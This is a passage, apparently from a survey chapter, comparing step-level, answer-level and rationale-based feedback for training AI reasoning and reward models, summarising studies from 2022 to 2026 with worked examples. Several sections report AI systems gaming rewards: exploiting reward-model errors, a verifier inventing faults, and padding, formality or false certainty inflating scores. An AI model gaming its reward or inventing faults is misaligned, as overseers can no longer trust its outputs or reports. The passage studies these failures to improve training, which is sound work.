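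The score is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.28. A good outcome reward model would score the same solution close to 1, because the answer is right. If another solution also reached 12 and each of its three steps had a probability of 0.95, the process model would score it 0.86 and rank it above the first. Multiplying penalises longer solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 score only 0.60. Lightman and colleagues also tried using the lowest step probability as the score, but multiplying worked best.

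Besides using these scores as rewards in training, developers can have the AI write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score.

### School mathematics in 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using grade-school word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. They trained one version of their model on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another on solutions written by people. Each version then wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer. The first was wrong 23.5% of the time and the second 22.3%, although the first needed only the final answer to each training problem, which takes at most four tokens (words or parts of words), while a written solution takes hundreds.

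The reasoning differed much more. People read solutions with right answers and looked for faulty steps. The table also includes versions that used a reward model to choose among the 96 solutions.

| What the model learned from | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | 14.2% | 3.7% |
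| Human solutions, then step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues report a reasoning error rate of 12.4% for their best model trained directly on answers alone and 3.8% for their best model trained on steps. But the 3.8% model had also imitated human solutions, and a model that imitated them and then trained on final answers did just as well. The human solutions therefore probably explain much of the gap. The raters who checked the steps also disagreed a lot. The 12.4% rate falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both raters saw it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

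The 5.5% in the second row is surprising because nobody labelled steps for that model. Its reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right. Yet across all steps, the reward model's predictions matched people's step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. A model trained on its scores therefore received something close to feedback on each step.

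They warn that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where a faulty step rarely leads to the right answer.

### Eight hundred thousand step labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labelers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and, for most of the project, stopped at the first mistake. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the latest version of the process reward model rated highly, since labeling obvious mistakes would have improved the model little.

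The researchers then tested the reward models on 500 competition problems, having each model pick one solution per problem from as many as 1,860. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both the outcome reward model and a simple majority vote at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as that number increased. On recent exams in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for the majority vote.

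Lightman and colleagues explain this by credit assignment, the problem of working out which step caused a failure. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so telling a model that one more attempt failed teaches it little. Step labels show where the error occurred.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* acknowledges that its large comparison was not a fair one. The outcome model had trained on about ten times as many solutions, but the process model's solutions were chosen to be instructive. The paper therefore includes a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model supplied the labels in place of humans, and small reward models trained on identical solutions. Step labels still produced better reward models than answer labels at every dataset size.

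It was unclear what to compare step labels with. Checking only final answers gives full marks to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the large process model gave each solution a single verdict, which caught many of these solutions. This baseline did noticeably better than answer checking but worse than step labels. They think it is the more relevant baseline, but invite readers to decide for themselves. However, the model reaches its verdict by inspecting the steps, so this is not outcome feedback in the strict sense. The gap between the two baselines suggests that looking at the reasoning helps even when the judge gives only one verdict per solution.

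Lightman and colleagues showed that step labels make a better judge of reasoning, but they deliberately did not use these scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their study therefore doesn't show whether an AI trained by that judge would reason better.

### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training at a much larger scale. DeepSeek's model R1-Zero learned to reason from one reward for right answers and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. A program checked both the answers and the format.

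For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. The training algorithm then compared each solution's reward, r, with the others:

Credit = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring the format reward. Each solution with a right answer then gets a credit of 1.73, and each solution with a wrong answer gets −0.58. Training makes everything in the solutions with right answers more likely, including any faulty steps, and everything in the others less likely.

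With this crude signal, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had labelled those habits as good.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. In general reasoning, steps are hard to define. Judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. And an AI in training learns to exploit a reward model's errors, so developers have to keep retraining the reward model. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at choosing among finished solutions, the use Lightman and colleagues had tested.

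The last reason also counts against learned outcome reward models, and DeepSeek avoided both outcome and process reward models for reasoning tasks. R1-Zero is therefore stronger evidence for preferring exact checks to learned reward models than for preferring feedback on answers to feedback on steps. DeepSeek also gave the final R1 model some feedback on its reasoning. Because R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

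Others have tried to add step scores without letting them outweigh the correctness of the answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a bonus for good steps can reward fluent solutions with wrong answers. It therefore compares wrong solutions only with one another. If two wrong solutions have step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.7, so they receive adjustments of +0.2 and −0.2. The model learns which wrong solution was better, but the adjustments average to zero, so wrong solutions as a group gain nothing. *VeriGate* (2026) starts from the same trade-off. A trustworthy check of the answer is hard to cheat but doesn't show which steps helped, while a process reward model scores the steps but can be biased or gamed.

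### Working out step scores from totals

R1-Zero's success raised the question of whether step labels contain anything that a learner could not work out from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) partly answer this with a theorem in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* They assume that each step earns a hidden reward and that a solution's score is the sum of these rewards. The learner receives each step's reward under process supervision, but only the sum under outcome supervision.

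Suppose a solution starts with step A or B and continues with C or D. The learner sees three totals:

A then C: 0.9

A then D: 0.6

B then C: 0.7

A is worth 0.2 more than B, and C is worth 0.3 more than D. B followed by D must therefore total 0.4, even though the learner has never seen that solution. Jia and colleagues do the same with large, noisy datasets by looking for the step rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals. The learner can then use these estimates as if someone had labelled the steps.

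This works only if the data cover the steps that the newly trained AI will take. Jia and colleagues measure coverage by how many times more often the new AI takes a step in a given situation than the AI that produced the data did, and they use the worst case, C. If the new AI takes some step in 20% of its solutions and the data contain it in 2%, C is at least 10. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals required coverage of whole solutions, which is far more demanding. If each of ten independent steps becomes twice as common, the full sequence becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as common. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of the steps is enough. With high probability, the error in estimating how well the new AI will score is at most a constant times:

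H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n the number of scored solutions, |R| the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. "No harder up to polynomial factors" means that the error grows as a power of H rather than exponentially. Even so, if solutions become twice as long, the learner needs 2³ = 8 times as many scored solutions to keep the same guarantee.

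For language models, the theorem's guarantee is usually weak with either kind of feedback. In the example, D is the same step whether it follows A or B. But a language model's situation at each step is usually all the text so far, which by the last step contains nearly the whole solution. Coverage of steps then becomes as demanding as coverage of whole solutions. The theorem also concerns learning from a fixed dataset. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds a fundamental gap between outcome and step feedback when a system must explore and collect its own data.

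More importantly, the theorem is about earning a high total. If the total records only whether the final answer is right, the mask solution earned full marks, and the learner will work out which steps lead to right answers, whether or not those steps are valid. The proof supports using outcome feedback to get more right answers, but it doesn't address faulty reasoning behind them.

### Grading whole proofs

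A proof may have no final answer to check. Partly for this reason, DeepSeek's researchers were judging reasoning again by late 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs, and also approved proofs with obvious flaws.

Researchers trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs. At first, it could get the full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if it made up the faults. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. After they added this model's judgments to the reward,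 the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before.

The model that writes the proofs also assesses its own work. Apart from a check on the format, its reward is:

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-criticism)

If the model writes a proof that deserves 0, it earns 0.24 for scoring the proof correctly and explaining the fault well, but nothing for claiming a perfect score. It earns 1 for a rigorous proof that it correctly rates as rigorous. The model therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it finishes.

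DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results took a lot of computing, with 64 candidate proofs per problem, 64 checks of each proof and up to 16 rounds of revision. Shao and colleagues also didn't train a matching model on final answers, so it's unclear how much the grading contributed. The results do show that a learned judge of reasoning can remain useful during large-scale training, which DeepSeek had doubted ten months earlier. Grading the whole proof helped because nobody had to decide where one step ended and the next began.

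### Right answers with worse reasoning

Two experiments from 2026 compare the kinds of feedback more directly, on small models. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used chess, where a program can check much of a player's analysis. They first taught models to write their analysis in a fixed format that covered candidate moves, what each captures, how play might continue and the chance of winning. They then rewarded one copy for its move alone and another for both its move and the accuracy of these claims. They repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a smaller model.

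| Training | Chess: best move | Chess: move fits the model's own analysis | Maths: right answer | Maths: correct arithmetic in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 44.6% | 63.8% |
| Answers rewarded | 54.1% | 31.2% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| Answers and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 98.5% | 76.3% | 90.5% |

The chess figures are for a model based on Meta's Llama. Trained on moves alone, it learned to play much better, but in nearly 70% of positions it chose a move that its own analysis did not rank first. Rewarding the claims as well fixed this mismatch. The extra feedback therefore improved the model's reasoning, but it hardly improved accuracy.

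Some of that improvement is unsurprising, because Kim and colleagues measured properties they had also rewarded. Ratings of the chess explanations by three other language models provide some independent evidence. On a five-point scale, the model rewarded for its claims scored 3.3, while an equally accurate model trained only on moves scored 2.3. The second model had not learned the format, which may explain part of the difference.

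Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, got nearly the opposite result. They trained a very small model on GSM8K, rewarding one version for right answers and another for the share of its steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution. The step-trained version answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, compared with 53.8% for the answer-trained version. But when they examined the reasoning on 45 problems, only 22% of the step-trained version's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% of the answer-trained version's. Their abstract says that step rewards improved reasoning, but these figures don't support that.

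The step-trained model wrote long solutions that repeated and sometimes contradicted themselves. Rewarding each matching calculation does little to encourage a model to connect the calculations. A mixture of nine parts step reward to one part answer reward produced the best reasoning, with 60% of solutions well formed and 61.1% of answers right. With only 45 problems, 22% and 40% are about 10 and 18 solutions, so a larger test could easily give a different result. Still, the result suggests that a model can learn to earn step rewards without learning to reason.

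### Finding mistakes without step labels

Uesato and colleagues found that an outcome reward model had come to imitate step labels, and a newer paper gives stronger evidence that feedback on answers can teach a model to judge steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the answer is right. They rewarded only that prediction. With 3,200 labelled solutions, the judge's score on a standard test of finding the first mistake rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A model trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5, though it was a different, older model.

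The written thinking was essential. The same training barely improved a similar judge's ability to find mistakes when it gave its labels without thinking first. A judge that checks the steps carefully is more often right about the answer, so rewarding right verdicts also rewards careful checking.

Fan and colleagues work out when this should happen. In bits, the information about the steps that the judge's thinking must contain is at least:

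uncertainty about the outcome before thinking − uncertainty due to the judge's errors − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once every step label is known

Suppose half of the solutions are right and the judge can't tell which without thinking, so the first term is 1 bit. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time after thinking, the second term is 0.47. In mathematics the step labels nearly determine whether the answer is right, so the last term might be 0.1, and the thinking must contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps. If the last term were 0.6, the total would be negative, and the formula would not guarantee that the thinking contains any information about the steps.

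The last term is probably larger when an AI searches the web or uses other tools, because the AI can take only reasonable steps and still fail by leaving something out. On such tasks, the same judge improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first mistake. Shortcuts can also spoil the method in mathematics, where one weaker model got better at predicting which solutions were wrong but worse at finding the mistake.

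*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) describes another way to avoid step labels. Its method trains a process reward model from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of this kind. Human step labels may therefore matter less in mathematics than they did in 2023, though checking the steps is still just as important.

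### Steps that people endorse

Almost all of this evidence comes from subjects where questions have a right answer. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ask whether models trained on step labels in mathematics, where errors are relatively unambiguous, will also find errors in medicine, law, language or biology. They built datasets of expert-checked reasoning in several fields so that researchers could test this.

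Step feedback may matter more in these fields. Uesato and colleagues point out that manipulating users, unlike making a slip in arithmetic, may raise the ratings they give, as with the flattering system. Training a judge on those ratings would not reward it for looking for the bad step.

But step labels are harder to get right. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the method as training a chain of thought that is "endorsed by humans". In the PRM800K dataset, this meant that a labeler found each step correct and reasonable. A medical chatbot might reason that stopping a drug suddenly is dangerous, that the doctor's schedule for stopping it avoids the danger, and that the patient's health next year matters more than relief this month. A doctor can check the first two steps. The last depends on what this patient would endorse after thinking about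 it, and a labeler who marks it correct is mostly reporting their own priorities.

Practical reasons also combine differently from the steps of a proof. One false step can ruin a proof, so it makes sense to multiply the probabilities that the steps are correct. But suppose the chatbot gives four separate reasons for following the schedule, and a reward model trained on patients' considered judgments gives them probabilities of endorsement of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The product is only 0.22, even though the patient could reject the last reason and still have three good ones. To grade such advice, a reward model would have to learn how much each reason matters and whether the others are enough without it, which labels on single steps don't record.

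## What explanations and critiques add to a bare preference

A patient who rejects one of the chatbot's four reasons for following the schedule can say so and add that the other three are enough. A bare preference conveys neither point. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit of information, and a reward model can attribute that choice to any feature on which the answers differ.

Rationales and critiques can supply much more information than a bare preference, but they help only if they are true and the training method uses them.

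### Separating size from colour

The person in the robot-arm example always chose a large red box over a small blue one, so a reward model could fit every choice by scoring colour. Hwang and colleagues try to prevent this by splitting each score into a part that the stated reason explains and a part that it doesn't.

A neural network turns each clip of the robot's behaviour into a list of numbers, φ. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the task description and the reason into lists of the same length, θ and ψ. The clip's score is φ·θ, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The method then separates the part of φ that points in the same direction as the reason:

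φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training minimises the sum of three terms, the last two multiplied by constants:

1. the misfit between the person's choice and the prediction from φ_reason·θ alone
2. the squared difference between the two clips' scores on φ_rest·θ
3. a penalty if the reason part makes up more than a set share of the total score

Suppose φ contains only one number for size and one for colour, and the task counts both equally. Suppose also that the reason points only along size. The large red box has a 2 for each number and the small blue box has a 0 for each. An ordinary reward model computes a gap of 4 and predicts the person's choice with 98% confidence, so it has little left to learn. The new method bases its prediction only on the size gap of 2, which gives 88% confidence, and adds a penalty of 2² = 4 for the colour gap. Training therefore widens the size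 gap and shrinks the colour gap.

The reason "the cube is larger" isn't enough by itself to identify size, because the language model processes only text. If the larger cube were always red, the network could learn to encode redness along the "larger" direction. The experiment avoided this by using several tasks. The larger cube was always red when a simulated arm had to pick it up and always blue when the arm had to place it somewhere. The same reason accompanied both tasks, and size was the only feature that matched it in both.

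The table shows how often each reward model ranked new pairs of clips correctly.

| What the reward model learned from | Picking up, usual colours | Picking up, colours swapped | Placing, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in one task | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Choices in both tasks | 95.3% | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Choices and reasons in both tasks | 99.3% | 82.0% | 94.0% |

Choices from both tasks helped little without the shared reason, and collecting more choices made little difference to the models trained without this method. But when the researchers trained on four tasks, the model with reasons did slightly worse at judging how the arm pulled a cube.

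Hwang and colleagues also tested reward models on a task left out of training. The models were trained on pushing an object, pushing it with a wall in the way, and picking and placing it with a wall in the way, then tested on picking and placing without the wall. The model trained on choices alone ranked 54.7% of pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Adding reasons to the training data raised this to 66.3%.

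None of these choices or reasons came from people. In the new-task experiment, a program scored each clip on parts of the job such as gripping and lifting, and it was more likely to give a part as the reason the more that part had favoured the preferred clip. People can invent their reasons, so the 66.3% result, which came from mostly accurate reasons, may be too optimistic for human ones.

### Reasons that make a preference count for more

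In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) collected reasons from people. They wanted to teach a car in a racing game to stay on the road without letting it learn by crashing. They trained a simulator on recordings of past drives. A person then drove in the simulator for about five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, and compared pairs of short clips from those drives.

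For each pair, the person says whether each clip is safe. If only one is, it wins automatically. If both are safe, the person picks the better one. The answer sets a label, μ, for how strongly the reward model should favour the first clip:

| Person's answer | μ |
|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 |
| Both are safe and the first is better | 0.75 |
| Both are unsafe, or both are safe and equally good | 0.5 |
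| Both are safe and the second is better | 0.25 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 |

If p is the reward model's predicted probability that the first clip is better, training minimises:

−μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

Training pushes on the gap between the two clips' scores with a strength equal to the distance between p and μ. At p = 0.5, that strength is 0.5 for a safety label and 0.25 for an ordinary preference. The push from an ordinary preference stops once p reaches 0.75, at a score gap of about 1.1, while the push from a safety label of 1 continues however wide the gap becomes. This shows only that training pushes harder on safety labels, though Kazantzidis and colleagues present it as a proof that the car will put safety first.

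After 500 comparisons, the car slowed down for bends and left the road significantly less often than cars trained on plain preferences, though it covered less of the track than the best of those cars. A car trained on a second person's answers never touched the grass in its test drives.

The two people's answers suggest why it makes sense to give safety more weight. Excluding pairs that either person skipped, they disagreed on about 2% of pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of pairs in which both clips were safe. The method therefore relies most on the judgments they shared, and it depends on those judgments being right. The car still drove well after the researchers altered 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but its driving broke down when more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

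Unlike the sentence about the larger cube, these reasons don't stop the reward model from relying on colour. When the researchers recoloured the road and the grass, the car drove much worse, probably because the reward model had learned that grey was good and green was bad. The method also lets a safety reason overrule the person's preference. Someone who would accept a wheel on the grass if the car took the bend much better has no way to say so, and the developer chooses how much more safety should count.

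### Answer, critique and revision

Critiques can be used to improve an answer as well as to judge it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to revise answers using critiques, by imitating examples that people had written. In one example, an answer summarising a story's setting placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique said the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer placed the story in a medieval kingdom in the game Minecraft.

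The larger models' revisions were better than their original answers, but it is less clear that the critiques caused the improvement. Revising after a critique worked better than revising without one only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best may have worked even better.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic turned the loop of critique and revision into a training method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a principle drawn at random from a short list, and rewrote it, then repeated the critique and rewrite several times with different principles. The researchers then trained a model to give the revised answers straight away. Next, the model used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices helped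 train a reward model for reinforcement learning.

Training used only the revised answers and then the choices, not the critiques. Bai and colleagues also found that writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large ones. A model can evidently improve an answer without correctly explaining what was wrong with it, since the largest model's revisions were generally less harmful than its original answers even though its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

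Saunders and colleagues similarly found that their models were better at choosing between two answers when they judged directly whether each was flawed than when they relied on the flaws they could describe. This gap persisted in larger models. A developer who collected only a model's critiques would therefore lose some of what the model could detect, which is a reason to collect verdicts as well.

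### Finding faults and inventing them

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people find faults in summaries of long passages. Some of the people saw eight critiques written by a model. The writers of one set of summaries had deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. People found this flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them.

The writers also judged whether the other faults people reported were real. They accepted 71% of those reported with help and 73% of those reported without it, so help hardly lowered the quality of the criticism. But people reported more faults with help, both real and false. Real ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the figures imply that false ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

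In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer code, using RLHF with contractors' ratings of its critiques. A contractor might easily prefer a fluent critique that missed the worst bug, so for most of the training data, contractors first planted a subtle bug in the code and described it. They then knew at least one serious fault that a good critique should mention when they rated critiques of that code. In a test, critics trained on data without planted bugs did much worse.

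CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed code without help. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But its critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than human ones did. Longer critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones, and McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and invented fewer.

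The researchers then ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's help, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had objected to and the 6% isn't limited to those. Some contractors may also have agreed with a critique because it sounded confident.

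This kind of feedback carries a general risk of rewarding persuasiveness. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) cites earlier research showing a gap between the explanations people prefer and those that help them. A critic trained on approval can therefore learn to sound convincing, just as RLHF can teach a model to write wrong answers that people accept. Planting known faults in code limits this risk. A doctor could do the same in medical advice by changing a dose, but a fault such as too much reassurance would be harder to plant because raters may not agree that it is one.

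### Reward models that write their reasons first

A reward model that outputs only a score leaves its reasons implicit. *R-Align* (2026) warns that such models may give too much weight to features like length and formatting, and describes a shift towards reward models that write a rationale before they judge.

Written reasoning can make a large difference when there is no right answer to check. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts, matched for length and free of factual and grammatical errors. Models that output only a score agreed with human preferences 52.7% of the time, while models that reasoned in writing first agreed 81.8% of the time. Both kinds did much better in some genres than in others. The comparison covered only seven reward models, which may have differed in other ways, and ordinary language models used as judges agreed with human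 preferences only 53.9% of the time.

*RationalRewards* (2026) reports a similar advantage for images. Its reward model learned from rationales that another model had written to fit people's recorded preferences, and outperformed open reward models that output only a score. Such rationales can help a reward model predict people's choices, but they are guesses about why people made them.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for advertisements of under 100 characters for a game called Tips. A human expert preferred the second reply because the first left out the game's name, ran over the limit and used hashtags, but noted that the second omitted something the user had asked for. OpenAI's o3 preferred the same reply and made three of these four points. The smaller o3-mini also preferred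 it but made none of them. It praised the emoji and the heading "Under 100 Characters" and did not count the characters.

Wang and colleagues trained judges to give reasons like those that people had written for the HelpSteer3 dataset. They used a language model to split each human rationale into separate points, and another to match these with the judge's list of reasons. The judge's reward was:

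reward = (sum of the precision at each match / number of human points) × verdict

The verdict counts as 1 if it agrees with the human choice and 0 otherwise. Precision at a match is the share of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, that match a human point. Suppose the human gave four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, so a judge with the right verdict scores (1 + 0.67)/4, or about 0.42. It would score 0.5 if its first and second reasons were the matches, which encourages it to list the important reasons first.

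Training on verdicts alone made an AI judge's reasons worse. It matched 21% of the points humans made, down from 25%, and 62% of its reasons praised one reply without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. When the judge was rewarded for both verdicts and reasons, it matched 37% of the human points and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Its average score on two tests of judging also rose from 80.3% to 84.6%. Rewarding reasons alone failed because the judge then gave verdicts that didn't follow from its reasons.

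Matching people's reasons is an imperfect measure of good judgment, because a judge gets no credit for finding a real fault that the human missed. The improvement also carried over only weakly to creative writing judged by other people, where the share of matched points rose from 24% to 25%.

### Rubrics

The separate points in these rationales resemble a rubric, but people wrote them after seeing the replies. A rubric sets out the criteria for a prompt in advance and usually gives each one a weight. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) uses rubrics written by doctors, in which each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A grader decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is:

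points for the criteria met / total of the positive points available

For the patient with the safe schedule, a doctor might give 10 points for explaining that the schedule avoids the danger of withdrawal, 5 for asking what worries the patient about stopping, and −8 for advising against the schedule. A reply that gives this explanation but doesn't ask about the patient's worries scores 10/15, or 0.67. A reply that asks kindly about the worries but then advises the patient to stay on the drug scores (5 − 8)/15, or −0.2.

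A rubric can record how much each consideration matters, which step labels leave out. A single bad point doesn't ruin an otherwise good reply unless the doctor writing the rubric gives it a large negative weight. But simply adding up the weights assumes that a criterion's importance doesn't depend on the situation. Asking about the patient's worries matters much less if the patient has just collapsed, and the doctor has to foresee that case and write a condition for it. The weights also express the doctor's priorities, which may differ from the patient's, whereas a patient's preference between two replies would reveal something about the patient's own priorities.

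### What a reward model rewards in practice

Even with good rubrics and rationales, developers need to check what a reward model has learned. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing answers and seeing whether the score changes.

In one method, a language model called the explainer reads two answers to the same question and proposes a behaviour, such as a friendlier tone, that might explain why a reward model scored them differently. Another model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The reward model then scores both edited answers. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The researchers paired explanations that passed with ones that failed and used the pairs for preference learning, so the explainer learned to propose the kind that pass.

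On one reward model, this training raised the pass rate from 32% to 48%. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 36% without special training, and an older method with a fixed list of features reached 21%. Even the best explainer's proposals failed about half the time, although all of them came with a plausible description. An edit can also accidentally change something else, so a pass is good evidence about a feature but not proof.

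He et al. found six superficial features that raised another reward model's scores, including padding, more formal wording, repeating details from the user's question and sounding more certain. For example, if a user asks how accurate an updated program will be, "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%" adds only formality to "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

To correct this, the researchers added such features to answers that people had rejected, then retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on knowing which features caused the problem. Its score on a general test of judgment fell slightly with both methods.

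Someone still has to decide which features are superficial. He and colleagues used a language model to help sort them, and one of the six features was giving a precise range of uncertainty. A made-up range is a trick, but a patient would have good reason to want an honest one. The edits show that the reward model responds to a feature, but they don't show whether people would endorse rewarding it.

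### Predicting the same person's later choices

The main argument for collecting reasons is that they show what someone will want next time. None of these experiments tests this directly by giving the same people new choices, but some come close.

The judges trained by Wang and colleagues agreed with the human verdicts about equally often during training, whether or not they also learned from human reasons. Learning from reasons helped on other tests, which largely covered subjects such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge. Reasons apparently taught the judge to check facts more carefully, but the results don't show that it understood those raters' preferences any better. Reasons also made little difference to the robot-arm reward models while the cubes kept their usual colours, but they helped when colour no longer indicated size.

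*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people were asked about the resulting behaviour, in this case the routes of a simulated off-road robot. To train the reward model, people compared 350 pairs of routes and tagged each choice with reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The model learned to predict both the choices and the tags. Some versions also had a penalty for scores that were very large or changed abruptly from one moment to the next. Three people then compared routes without knowing which robot had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred each robot's routes when the learned reward had a weight of 0.1 or 0.2 in the robot's training.

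| What shaped the reward model | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 65% | 67% |
| Choices and the penalty | 68% | 82% |
| Choices, reasons and the penalty | 67% | 80% |

Adding reasons to choices alone roughly doubled approval at the lower weight and nearly tripled it at the higher one. But the penalty, which contains no information about what anyone wanted, did at least as well, and adding reasons to it did not raise approval further. The reasons may therefore have helped mostly by making the scores steadier. They had one other benefit, as the robot trained with both reasons and the penalty stayed farthest from obstacles. Nayak and colleagues don't say whether the three judges were the people who had chosen the original routes.

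Collecting reasons also takes time that developers could spend collecting more choices. In the racing game, the difference was small. A plain comparison took 7.1 seconds on average and one with a safety reason took 7.9, so 500 comparisons with reasons took about as long as 556 without. Written critiques can take much longer. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues spent about fifty minutes on each one. But developers may not need a reason for every choice. When Hwang and colleagues kept only a quarter of the reasons, their reward model still ranked 78% of the colour-swapped pairs correctly in the cube-picking task, compared with 82% with all the reasons.

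A direct test would give two groups of patients the same amount of time to compare medical replies, with one group also explaining its choices. Weeks later, the researchers would show the same patients new pairs that separate features that usually appear together, such as a blunt reply that is honest about a danger and a warm one that hides it. They would also repeat some of the old pairs, because a reward model is unlikely to predict choices that patients make inconsistently.

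The researchers would need one more comparison, because asking for reasons may improve the choices themselves. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that it makes raters judge more carefully. To separate this effect from the value of the explanations, the researchers could train another reward model on the choices of the patients who gave reasons, but leave out the reasons. If this model predicted the patients' later choices as well as the one trained with the reasons, developers would still have good grounds for asking people to explain their choices, but little need to train on the explanations.

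## Do people know the reasons for their own preferences?

Developers who train on people's explanations assume that people can report why they preferred one answer to another. Psychologists have doubted this since the 1970s, and a 2026 experiment raised the same doubt about people who rate AI answers. Some of the evidence also suggests that people's choices are less settled than a click implies, which is a problem for outcome feedback too.

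### Four identical pairs of stockings

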